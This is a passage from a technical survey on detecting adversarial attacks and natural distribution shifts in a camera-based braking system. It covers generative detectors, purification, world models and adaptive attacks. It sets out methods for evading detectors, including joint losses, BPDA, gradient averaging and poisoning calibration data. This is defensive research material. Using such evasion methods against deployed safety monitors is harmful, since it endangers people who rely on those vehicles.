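With no misses in 92 rainy runs, the miss rate in rain is below about 3.2% at 95% confidence, under the same assumptions as the bound for FGSM. An engineer can use this figure for rain like that in the test because rain, unlike an attack, is not chosen to evade the detector. The figure may not hold for a different mix of weather, but more driving in the new conditions would give a better estimate.

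A low average miss rate does not limit the worst case. Suppose a detector misses one harmful image in 1,000. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent candidates offline has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, and can then reuse it whenever the same scene comes up. Using gradients makes the search much faster. The perfect result against FGSM was also an average over random starting frames.

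Natural shifts usually affect the whole image and last for a while. Rain, for example, alters most of the image for minutes, so the CUSUM total has time to grow. An attack can be confined to a small patch and to the last 10 m of an approach.

Time matters even more for methods that test a batch of images at once. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier batch test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. At the braking system's frame rate, 100 images take five seconds to collect and 20 take one. The paper's own test, which also measures how widely the images' features are spread, worked almost perfectly with batches of ten at a budget of 4/255. But that result may not carry over to the braking system, because consecutive frames recorded during one approach resemble one another far more than ten separate photographs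 do.

A natural shift can also be harmless. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many of these settings, the cart's movements became very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the pole stayed safely upright, so an alarm for unfamiliar movements would have gone off needlessly. Attacks can also fail, as about a third of the painted-line attacks did, but a successful attack by definition causes a harmful error.

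### On and off the manifold

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. According to a common hypothesis, they lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Moving along the manifold changes the scene, for example by bringing the car ahead closer. Moving off it produces images that a camera would almost never record, such as a clean road covered in fine speckle. If an attack has to move an image off the manifold, a good generative model should detect it.

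Song and colleagues found that common attacks make images less likely under PixelCNN, a generative model. PixelCNN assigns each colour value a probability based on the preceding values, then multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, attacks that changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels typically lowered the likelihood by several orders of magnitude. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a loss of 0.01 bits per value makes the whole image nearly two billion times less likely.

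However, random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood. The classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean images and none of those altered by a multi-step attack. PixelCNN was therefore detecting fine disturbances whether or not they did any harm, a possibility the braking test had not ruled out. Song and colleagues also used the model to clean images before classifying them, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a later attack that broke this defence.

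In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured the distance from attacked images to the manifold directly. They generated the original images by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold.

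Attacks plausibly move images off the manifold of natural images, because most directions of change lead off it. If an image has 784 pixels and the manifold has 10 dimensions, only about 1.3% of a random change's squared length lies along the manifold, on average. Attacks are not random, but a well-trained classifier makes few errors on the manifold, so the easiest errors to find are off it.

Classifiers also make errors on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found such errors by altering the latent code $z$ instead of the pixels, looking for a small change $\zeta$ that made the classifier mislabel the decoded image $g(z+\zeta)$. The changes to the images were meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. These errors were much harder to find than standard adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors, the kind that more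 training data reduces. More data did not reduce errors under off-manifold attacks.

For the braking system, an on-manifold example would be a realistic picture of the car ahead with an unlucky combination of colour, shadow and position. The VAE could reconstruct it well while the distance network misjudged the distance. Such a scene could also arise by chance, so it is an attack only if someone arranged it, and otherwise a natural failure.

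Newer attacks produce inputs closer to the manifold. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images that fool classifiers. In maps of a classifier's internal features, these images cluster between the true class and the attacker's target class. The maps are only suggestive because they reduce many dimensions to two, but the images clearly differ from speckle.

An attack computed on one network often fails on others because it exploits quirks of that network off the data manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) proposes suppressing the off-manifold part of the change by simple means, such as resizing the image or reducing its colour depth, while keeping within the budget. An attacker who does not know about a detector might still do this to fool an unknown distance network, and would make detection harder as a side effect.

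### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Even a good generative model can rate the wrong images as likely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10. A flow is an invertible network that turns images into simple noise, so it can compute the exact probability density of any image. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

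A flow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and the difference over a whole image is about 3,300 bits. VAEs and PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

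The same kind of model had reacted strongly to faint noise in the PixelDefend tests. The two results are compatible because neighbouring pixels are harder to predict when there is noise and easier to predict in large smooth areas. Song and colleagues had noticed that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", since changes that raise the likelihood are harder to detect.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give one of several partly overlapping explanations in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In many dimensions, the points with the highest density are not typical samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from it. The paper proposes flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This worked in several of the difficult cases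 but not all.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) focuses on how simple the new images are. If they come from a distribution $Q$ and the model's density is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

where the entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the new images are. Very uniform images have low entropy, which can outweigh a large divergence from the training data.

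*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign high likelihood. Probability is density times volume, so a thin enough region can have high density but almost no probability. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a sheet 1 unit wide and long and 0.0001 thick, and the rest in a thread 1 unit long and 0.0001 thick in both other directions. The density in the thread is ten times higher, but the model generates a point there only once in 1,000 draws. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as normal only if it has high likelihood and the model also allows it to vary in many directions.

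*Resultant* (2024) still calls the underlying cause unresolved, and recent remedies rely less on the raw likelihood of the pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that likelihood computed on features from a pre-trained network works about as well as the best methods. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each image more strongly the less it resembles stored normal examples. This corrected the ordering even when the flow received noise instead of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored examples accounts for most of the correction.

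*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection, illustrated with single numbers instead of images. Normal data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and abnormal data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it treats numbers far below 0 as being as abnormal as numbers far above it. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal data badly but detects better, with an AUROC of about 0.92. The best score depends on what the abnormal inputs look like, and normal data contain no information about that.

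The Vanderbilt detector uses reconstruction error, which is closely related to likelihood in a VAE and may share this weakness. Rain adds detail that the decoder has to reproduce, but fog and darkness remove detail, so they could lower the error while making the distance harder to estimate. Cai and colleagues use night driving as their example of covariate shift, but none of the braking studies tests night driving.

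The detector's p-value is also one-sided. An image that is suspiciously easy to reconstruct gets a p-value near 1, which never leads to an alarm. Using $2\min(p, 1-p)$ instead would flag both extremes and only slightly weaken the evidence from large reconstruction errors.

### Telling an attack from a shift

A generative detector trained on normal images has no examples of attacks or shifts, so an unusual score is not enough to tell which one caused it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their batch test, which checks whether two distributions are equal and so may also flag benign shifts. Distinguishing attacks from shifts requires another signal, and the most promising one is the behavior of the attacked network.

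*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares the changes that attacks and harmless alterations cause in each layer of a classifier. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, four kinds of attack pushed at least one layer past its normal limit in 87.51% of cases, compared with 3.57% for cropping, flipping or adding random noise. Attacks tended to cause one or two large jumps, while the effects of harmless alterations were spread more evenly. This method separates the two much better than PixelCNN's likelihood does, because random noise no longer looks like an attack.

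The separation is imperfect, however. Some images from Carlini–Wagner and from AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, stayed within the normal limits in every layer. A detector built on the same idea also flagged too many inputs under severe natural shifts. Recalibrating it on normal images from the new conditions brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but the engineer first had to know that those images were harmless. Monitoring only the attacked network's final output can fail completely. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a text classifier assigned successful attacks scores similar to those of safe text.

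Attacks are also rare, so most alarms would still have natural causes even after a good second test. If unfamiliar weather occurs on one drive in 100 and an attack on one in a million, and the detector catches both, only about one alarm in 10,000 comes from an attack. If a second test singled out attacks at the rates in *A Few Large Shifts*, about one in 400 of the remaining alarms would come from an attack. Independent evidence of a natural shift would help more. A rain sensor can confirm rain, and a clock can confirm darkness, although an attacker could wait for bad weather.

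### Adapting to rain and adapting to an attacker

In the first second after an alarm, it matters little whether the cause is an attack or a natural change, although the right response depends on it afterwards. In both cases the distance estimate may be wrong, so the car should at first rely on it less, for example by slowing down gently or using another sensor.

The best long-term response to a natural shift is usually to learn from it. An engineer can add night images to the training set, or extend the calibration set so that ordinary rain stops causing alarms. Lin and colleagues automate part of this by saving the trajectories their monitor predicted badly and training new predictors on them. Test-time adaptation goes further and updates a network during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives.

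An attacker who supplies the inputs can exploit all of these methods. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on a chosen input carrying a trigger. The network's other predictions keep their natural distribution, so a monitor designed to detect a general decline would miss the attack.

Recalibrating a detector carries a similar risk. Suppose an engineer recalibrates after a series of alarms, and a tenth of the new calibration images come from an attack whose images all score higher than normal images. Later images from the same attack then get p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An alarm that triggers at p-values below 0.01 would catch only one in ten of them, although it caught all of them before the recalibration.

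An engineer should keep the frames that caused an alarm and establish where they came from before using them for training or calibration, because once an attack has entered the calibration set, the detector treats it as normal on every later drive. This check slows adaptation to real changes in the weather, but a car can drive more cautiously in the rain for a few weeks.

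## Diffusion models, GANs and models that predict the next observation

A VAE blurs fine detail, so ordinary reconstruction errors can hide a small attack on the braking system. It also scores each frame without using the one before. Diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs) usually produce sharper images. Models that predict the next observation use earlier frames, and some can replace a false observation as well as detect it. Most of these models need more computing time than a VAE, and the braking system has only 50 milliseconds per frame.

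### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, define a diffusion model as a generative model that learns to invert a noising process. The noising takes a training image $x_0$ and, at each step $i$, shrinks its pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\beta_i$. A single formula gives the result after any number of steps:

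$$x_i = \sqrt{\gamma_i}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\gamma_i}\,\eta, \qquad \gamma_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i}(1-\beta_j)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel. As $i$ grows, $\gamma_i$ falls towards zero and the image disappears into the noise. A network $\hat{\eta}$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to estimate the noise by minimising $\|\eta - \hat{\eta}(x_i, i)\|^2$. The learned reverse step removes part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise $\eta'$:

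$$x_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}\left(x_i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_i}}\,\hat{\eta}(x_i,i)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,\eta'$$

To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs every reverse step. A defence starts from the received image instead.

### Comparing an image with its purified copy

Purification aims to remove the attack while preserving the scene, by adding a moderate amount of noise to the received image and then running the reverse steps. In the earlier linear example, the attack moved the output by 2. Random noise five times as large as the attack moves the output by only about 0.1 and leaves the attack's contribution in place, so the reverse steps have to remove the attack by redrawing fine detail as it would look in a normal image.

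If $P(x)$ is the purified image and $f$ the distance network, a detector can measure either of two changes:

$$s_{\text{image}}(x) = \|x - P(x)\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_{\text{output}}(x) = |f(x) - f(P(x))|$$

The image score has a milder form of the VAE's problem, because the purifier also redraws harmless detail such as a number plate. The output score reflects only changes that affect the estimated distance, so a badly redrawn speed-limit sign should hardly matter. VisionGuard used the same idea with JPEG compression in place of a generative model. Anyone proposing a diffusion purifier for the braking system should therefore show that it outperforms JPEG compression, which needs far less computation.

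The amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the attack in place and too much changes the scene. If the car ahead is 20 pixels wide at 80 m, redrawing it one pixel narrower makes it look about 4 m further away, an error ten times the regression model's average. An attacker who knows about the purifier can also compute gradients through it, a technique that Alotaibi and Ahmed list among the established methods for attacking image models.

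### The gradient of the density

The noise estimate also approximates the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which the diffusion literature calls the score:

$$\nabla \log p_i(x_i) \approx -\frac{\hat{\eta}(x_i,i)}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_i}}$$

The gradient points towards more probable nearby images, and its length can serve as a nonconformity score. Suppose normal images vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, and an attack moves an image 0.02 along it. For a Gaussian density, the gradient's length is the displacement divided by the variance, which is 200. The same displacement along a direction in which normal images vary by 0.3 gives only 0.22. The gradient's length is therefore much more sensitive to moves off the manifold than to changes that are common in normal scenes.

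Measuring the gradient at a higher noise level weakens this signal, which falls from 200 to 7.7 with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. But some noise is needed to cover regions where the network had little training data, because it estimates the gradient poorly there. The gradient also doesn't measure how probable an image is overall. It is zero at any peak of the density, so an unfamiliar image on a small peak would look normal.

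This detector needs one network pass per noise level, and the passes can run in parallel, while a purifier has to run its steps in sequence. EPS-AD, a diffusion-based detector, combines gradients from many noise levels. Zhou and colleagues object that such single-image detectors do not explicitly control their false-alarm rate. An engineer can easily fix that by ranking the gradient's length against the lengths from a calibration set, as the braking studies do with reconstruction error.

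### USAD, a batch test without a generative model

The detector that Zhou and colleagues propose in *USAD* uses features from the last hidden layer of the attacked classifier to test whether a batch of new images has the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. The detector is not generative, but an engineer could use it with a generative model by replacing the classifier's features with latent codes or reconstruction errors.

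USAD combines two statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread:

$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{new}})^2$$

Zhou and colleagues use a Gaussian similarity measure, which makes $V$ equal to 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in the set. The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), compares how stable the features are in the two sets. The detector adds small random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together, and compares the resulting patterns. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, where the features should react differently to noise.

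The detector weights the two statistics by their variability and correlation on clean data. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the clean and new images together, recomputes the combined statistic, and takes the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 batches detected with a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attacks also try to keep the statistic in that row low.

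| Statistic | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Combined (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

VD alone detects every ordinary PGD batch but is easy to evade. Attackers are much less successful when they have to evade both statistics at once, which is a good reason to combine scores that respond to different things.

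These results are less encouraging for a control loop. A batch of ten frames takes half a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate per batch means 360 false alarms an hour. In larger batches, an attack that has just begun affects a smaller share of the images. When 10 of 50 images were attacked, USAD detected 35.0% of the batches and VD alone 77.8%. Because consecutive frames look alike, VD could also flag every normal stretch of road if its reference set contains separate scenes.

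### Generators, discriminators and plant sensors

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Raising an alarm when $D(x)$ is low takes only a single pass, but in theory the method is flawed. The discriminator is trained to detect the generator's mistakes, and an attack need not resemble them. For a fixed generator with density $p_G$, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + p_G(x))$. If the generator is perfect, this equals ½ on every normal image. Where both densities are practically zero, as they may be for an attacked image, training puts almost no constraint on the discriminator's output.

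Generator inversion instead searches for the code whose image comes closest to the input, and uses the remaining error as the score:

$$s_{\text{inv}}(x) = \min_z \|x - G(z)\|^2$$

A VAE's encoder finds a code $z$ in one pass, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so the detector has to search for $z$ by gradient descent. If each step takes 2 milliseconds, the braking system has time for 25 steps. A normal image gets a large error if the search stalls, or if the generator never learned to produce that kind of image because it was rare in the training data, a common failure known as mode collapse. However, a GAN's images are less blurred than a VAE's, so a good match leaves less ordinary error that could hide an attack.

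GANs are easier to use on industrial plants, where each observation is a short list of sensor and actuator readings. Feng, Ng and Easwaran mention a GAN detector of this kind in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021). They explain that the recurrent networks suited to time series would become too large for video on embedded hardware.

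MAD-GAN, a 2019 detector for multivariate time series, trains a recurrent generator and discriminator on windows of normal readings. Its score combines the inversion error with the discriminator's output. Suppose an attacker freezes a tank's level reading at an ordinary value while the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off. Each reading is normal by itself, but the level should be rising. A model of all the readings over time can detect this contradiction, unlike separate limits on each sensor. If the plant reports once a second, the detector has time for 500 inversion steps of 2 milliseconds each.

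An adversarial autoencoder combines features of a VAE and a GAN by replacing the VAE's KL term with a discriminator for the codes. The prior can then be any distribution that is easy to sample, and the encoder still computes a code in one pass. Potteiger and colleagues used the model to produce a nonconformity score for the Vanderbilt p-values and martingale. Their presentation illustrates the method with day and night scenes but gives no error rates, so it does not show whether the model improves on the VAE.

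### Frames that cannot follow one another

About 60 m from the obstacle in the normal braking run, the car is moving at about 75 km/h and covers 1.05 m per frame. If the distance is 60 m in one frame, it has to be close to 58.95 m in the next, because braking as hard as the tyres allow changes that figure by only about a centimetre. A single-frame VAE would accept a sharp image of a car 80 m away because the image is normal by itself, even though it cannot be the next frame.

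Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, turn this idea into a rule for an agent that plays simple games. The agent keeps a set $\mathcal{B}_t$ of possible true states. After each action it works out the set $R(\mathcal{B}_t)$ of states reachable in one step, and keeps those within the attack budget ε of the new observation $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$:

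$$\mathcal{B}_{t+1} = R(\mathcal{B}_t) \cap \{s : \|s - \tilde{s}_{t+1}\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

In the braking example, suppose the true distance was between 59.5 and 60.5 m, so the next distance must be between about 58.4 and 59.5 m. If the observation is 80 m and the attacker can shift it by up to 25 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 55 to 105 m. This contains the whole predicted range, so the overlap is still about 58.4 to 59.5 m. If the attacker could shift it by at most 5 m, the ranges would not overlap. Some assumption would then have to be wrong, which would be a natural reason for an alarm. Sun and Zheng use the set of possible states only to choose safer actions. Computing this set exactly is impractical for large state spaces, so they approximate it with a recurrent network that produces 30 candidate states.

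For camera images, a network can predict the whole next frame. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained such a predictor on a million frames from each of five Atari games. It receives the previous frames and actions and produces a predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$. The detector then compares the action probabilities π that the agent computes from the two frames, and raises an alarm if

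$$\|\pi(\hat{x}_t) - \pi(x_t)\|_1 > H$$

for a fixed threshold $H$. For the braking system, the difference between two distance estimates would take the place of the left-hand side. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

Lin and colleagues' method compared favourably with three detectors that judge one frame at a time, including an autoencoder with nearly the same network and the same amount of training data. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.003, which is less than one brightness level, and only those that changed the agent's action were counted. Lin and colleagues also attacked 200 frames in a row, about 13 seconds of play, and the agent's action probabilities for the predicted and observed frames remained visibly different. The predictor also received attacked frames throughout, but the attacker knew nothing about the defence and targeted the agent, and the attacks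 apparently had little effect on the predictor.

Researchers now often call such predictors world models. A good one could catch impossible sequences and also reduce the problems that dependence between frames caused for the CUSUM detector. A road sign that a VAE reconstructs badly in every frame should produce a large prediction error mainly in the first frame. The betting monitors in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* could use these prediction errors directly if the world model supplied trustworthy probabilities.

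### Motion without appearance

Feng and colleagues use optical flow, the apparent movement of each small patch between frames, instead of predicting images. They compute it from seven consecutive frames. A VAE with separate encoders for horizontal and vertical motion learns the normal patterns. The detector's score is the KL divergence between the codes and the prior, so it does not need the decoder at run time.

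In simulated driving, the AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.992 for hazards such as a car cutting in or rain falling, while two earlier single-frame VAEs reached at most 0.81. On real street images with artificial rain, however, one of those VAEs did slightly better, at 0.871 against 0.834. In the sudden-movement test, only 48% of alarms were correct when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the hazards, despite the high AUROC. A prior fitted to the training data raised that share to 83%.

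The test included no attacks. Optical flow discards most texture, so it might miss faint speckle that badly misleads a distance network. It should be better at catching a replayed or frozen video, if normal motion rarely looks similar. A frozen image and the view from a parked car both show no movement, so the detector would also need the car's speed to tell them apart.

Fog hardly changes the flow either. For poor visibility, Feng and colleagues add a reconstruction score that corrects for unusually simple images, which addresses the concern that fog and darkness may lower the error. Their printed formula multiplies the score by the smaller of 1 and a ratio that exceeds 1 for simple images, so it leaves the scores of simple images unchanged. They presumably meant the larger.

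### Restoring the observation

DP-DQN, also from Sun and Zheng, uses a diffusion model to restore images but doesn't flag adversarial inputs. It starts the reverse diffusion process from the observed frame and produces four purified versions. The agent estimates each action's future reward under every version, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an unprotected agent scored −21 against the strongest attack at a budget of 15/255. DP-DQN, which combines purification by a diffusion model with a cautious choice of action, scored 19.3. Nearly all of the improvement came from the diffusion model, since purification alone scored 18.8, which is indistinguishable from 19.3 over ten games, and caution alone scored −21. Sun and Zheng nevertheless stress the importance of combining the two.

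Restoring every frame lowers performance when there is no attack. In Freeway, another Atari game, the unprotected agent scored 34 and DP-DQN scored 28.8, a loss of 15%. DP-DQN's caution may explain part of the loss. A system that restores every frame has no false alarms, but it incurs this kind of loss all the time.

Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of the attacker's budget. They use one trained policy at all budgets, but run 10 reverse steps against small attacks and 30 against large ones. For a faster version, they chose the noise and sampling settings separately for each attack in Pong. A real defender does not know which attack is coming. Using 30 steps throughout would be a fairer test of the slower version, since extra steps did not reduce its score in their experiments.

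DP-DQN's original diffusion model processes one observation at a time. DMBP (Yang and Xu, 2024), built for simulated robots, also uses history. Each observation is a list of 11 or 17 positions and speeds. The noise-estimating network receives the current observation, the last action and the previous four restored states, which guides each reverse step toward a state that could have followed that action and those states. DMBP runs the 10-step reverse process 50 times in parallel and averages the results.

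Each restored state becomes part of the history used to restore the next, so errors can accumulate. Ordinary diffusion training supplies the true history, so the network doesn't learn to handle its own errors. Yang and Xu therefore train it on short sequences in which it continues from its own estimates. In the hardest case they studied, errors accumulated severely with ordinary training, and training on six-step sequences largely prevented this.

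The table shows scores for one controller of a hopping robot, with disturbances of at most 0.10 per reading. A random controller scores about 0 and an expert about 100. This controller scored 95.7 without disturbance.

| Disturbance | Without DMBP | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 33.9 | 94.9 |
| Noise chosen to change the action most | 9.9 | 38.3 |
| Noise chosen to look worst for future reward | 51.2 | 62.5 |

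DMBP almost completely repaired the damage from random noise, but not from noise of the same size chosen by an attacker. The attacker only picked the worst of 20 random samples, so a proper search would probably do more damage. However, Yang and Xu let the attacker choose after seeing DMBP's output, which is more than the braking tests allowed. Other controllers recovered better, up to 97.5 against the action-changing attack. In a few tests with another training set, DMBP lowered the score.

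DMBP can also fill in missing readings. At each reverse step it inserts the known readings with the appropriate amount of noise and lets the network estimate the rest. Controllers trained on varied data lost little performance with up to five readings missing. If a detector can tell which sensor is under attack, the system can discard that sensor's value and estimate the correct one from the other sensors.

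Three requirements make DMBP hard to deploy. It must start from the true first state, and *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a simple use of DMBP underperforms because of this dependence. The same paper notes that someone has to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and size of noise. *ADG* (2025) adds that DMBP needs clean training data, so it offers no protection if the attacker has already tampered with that data.

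### Fitting into the control period

The table compares running times with the braking system's 50-millisecond period. The comparison is rough because the hardware and image sizes differ. The DP-DQN times include the time the agent takes to choose an action.

| Method | Time per observation | Share of a 50 ms period |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with ten reconstructions (2021 braking study) | 21 ms | 0.4 |
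| Optical-flow VAE on a Raspberry Pi | 58 ms | 1.2 |
| DP-DQN, standard diffusion | 152 ms | 3.0 |
| DP-DQN, distilled diffusion | 11 ms | 0.2 |
| Diffusion repair of driving images (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000–2,000 ms | 20–40 |

Distillation makes DP-DQN much faster by training a network to do the work of many reverse steps in a few. It slightly lowered DP-DQN's score against the strongest attack in Pong, from 19.3 to 18.2. But the times were measured on a powerful graphics card, with greyscale images of only 84 by 84 pixels. The game simulator also pauses until the agent chooses an action. Standard DP-DQN would be too slow to play Pong in real time at the usual 15 decisions a second.

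DMBP's 50 repetitions can run in parallel, but its 10 steps must run one after another, so each step would have to take less than 5 milliseconds in the braking loop. Filling in missing readings takes 100 steps or more, which leaves at most half a millisecond for each. The optical-flow detector has another delay, because its seven frames span 0.3 seconds and a new attack at first affects only the last of them.

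### When to restore and when to raise an alarm

Restoring is most useful when an alarm would come too late for anyone to act on it. In the last 10 m before the obstacle, for example, a usable distance estimate is more useful than a warning. An unnecessary restoration also does little harm if the restored distance is close to the measured one, whereas a false alarm may trigger an emergency stop.

A generative model may not be the best way to estimate the distance to a stationary obstacle. The car can instead take the last trusted estimate and subtract the distance it has travelled since. If its speed reading is off by 1%, the error over the last 35 m is 0.35 m, which is less than the distance network's usual error. This method fails as soon as the obstacle moves, and a learned predictor would then be more useful.

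A restorer can also erase something real. If the training data contains no overturned lorries, a purifier that pulls every image towards familiar scenes could replace one with an empty road. The system should instead raise an alarm for unfamiliar input. A restorer can also leave a false scene unchanged if the attacker makes it realistic. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) defeated both DMBP and DP-DQN this way in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*.

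Restoring observations without raising an alarm hides attacks, even the ones it repairs. A detector placed after the restorer receives only clean-looking frames, and the attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. The detector should compare the raw observation with the restored one before the controller uses either, and the CUSUM total should grow with the difference.

The system also needs a limit on how long it relies on restored observations. During a sustained attack, each new restored state depends more on earlier restored states and less on what the camera recorded. A car could use restored states to brake smoothly for a second or two, but it should not use them to continue its journey. The collision monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* requires correct obstacle positions. It could use restored estimates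 during that time, with a margin that widens with every frame since the last trusted one.

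## Adaptive attacks on generative detectors in image classification

None of the braking studies tested an adaptive attack. Most of the careful tests come from image classification, where researchers have attacked a series of published defences. Results from before 2025 are out of date because both the defences and the classifiers they protect have changed, but newer defences have failed in much the same ways.

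### Attacking the component and the detector together

A VAE's encoder and decoder are neural networks, so the reconstruction error is a differentiable function of the image, just like the output of the distance network. An attacker who has both can minimise one combined loss within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} \; J(\tilde{x}, y^{\text{target}}) + \lambda \max\left(s(\tilde{x}) - h,\; 0\right)$$

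The first term measures how far the component's output is from the one the attacker wants. In the second term, $s$ is the detector's score, $h$ is the highest score that raises no alarm, and λ sets the weight of evading the detector. The second term is zero for every input that passes the detector, so the attacker gains nothing by making an image look more normal than necessary. PGD can minimise the combined loss in the same way as the first term alone.

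A conformal p-value ranks the score against calibration scores, so it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This does not obstruct the attack, because the attacker can lower the score directly, and lowering the score never lowers the p-value.

An attacker can also raise the score of a typical normal image somewhat without the detector flagging it. If the detector flags 1% of normal images, the threshold is at the 99th percentile of their scores, while the typical image is at the median. And an image with 3,072 colour values can change in 3,072 independent directions. To a first approximation, holding the score constant rules out only one of them. Joint attacks become hard only if nearly every change that fools the component also raises the score. The latent generator in the VAE for regression is meant to create this link.

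### Why random and many-step defences mislead weak tests

A gradient-based attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the gradient doesn't help the attacker find an adversarial input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on unhelpful gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly.

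Some operations have no usable gradient. Rounding a pixel value, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to step in. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), running the real operation forwards but computing the gradient through a smooth substitute. For a defence that cleans images, the substitute can be a function that returns the image unchanged, since such a defence has to return something close to its input.

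BPDA defeated JPEG compression in this way. VisionGuard also uses JPEG compression, but it compares the classifier's outputs on the original and compressed images, so an attacker has to fool the classifier on both. That may be harder, but the missing gradient alone would not protect VisionGuard.

A random defence gives a different gradient each time, and a step that suits one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over the randomness ω instead:

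$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[J_{\omega}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\nabla_x J_{\omega}(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x J_{\omega_k}(x)$$

If the random part of the gradient is ten times as large as the useful part, averaging 100 draws makes them about equal. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced that classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. An attacker could average over the random reconstructions of a VAE in the same way.

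Defences with many steps cause a third problem for the attacker, because the gradient of the whole process is the product of the gradients of its steps. Over 100 steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% at each step leaves about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% at each step multiplies it by almost 14,000. BPDA can skip the steps when computing the gradient. The attacker can also search over latent codes instead of pixels, so that every candidate image lies on the generative model's manifold and an ideal purifier would leave it unchanged.

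### Ten detectors in 2017

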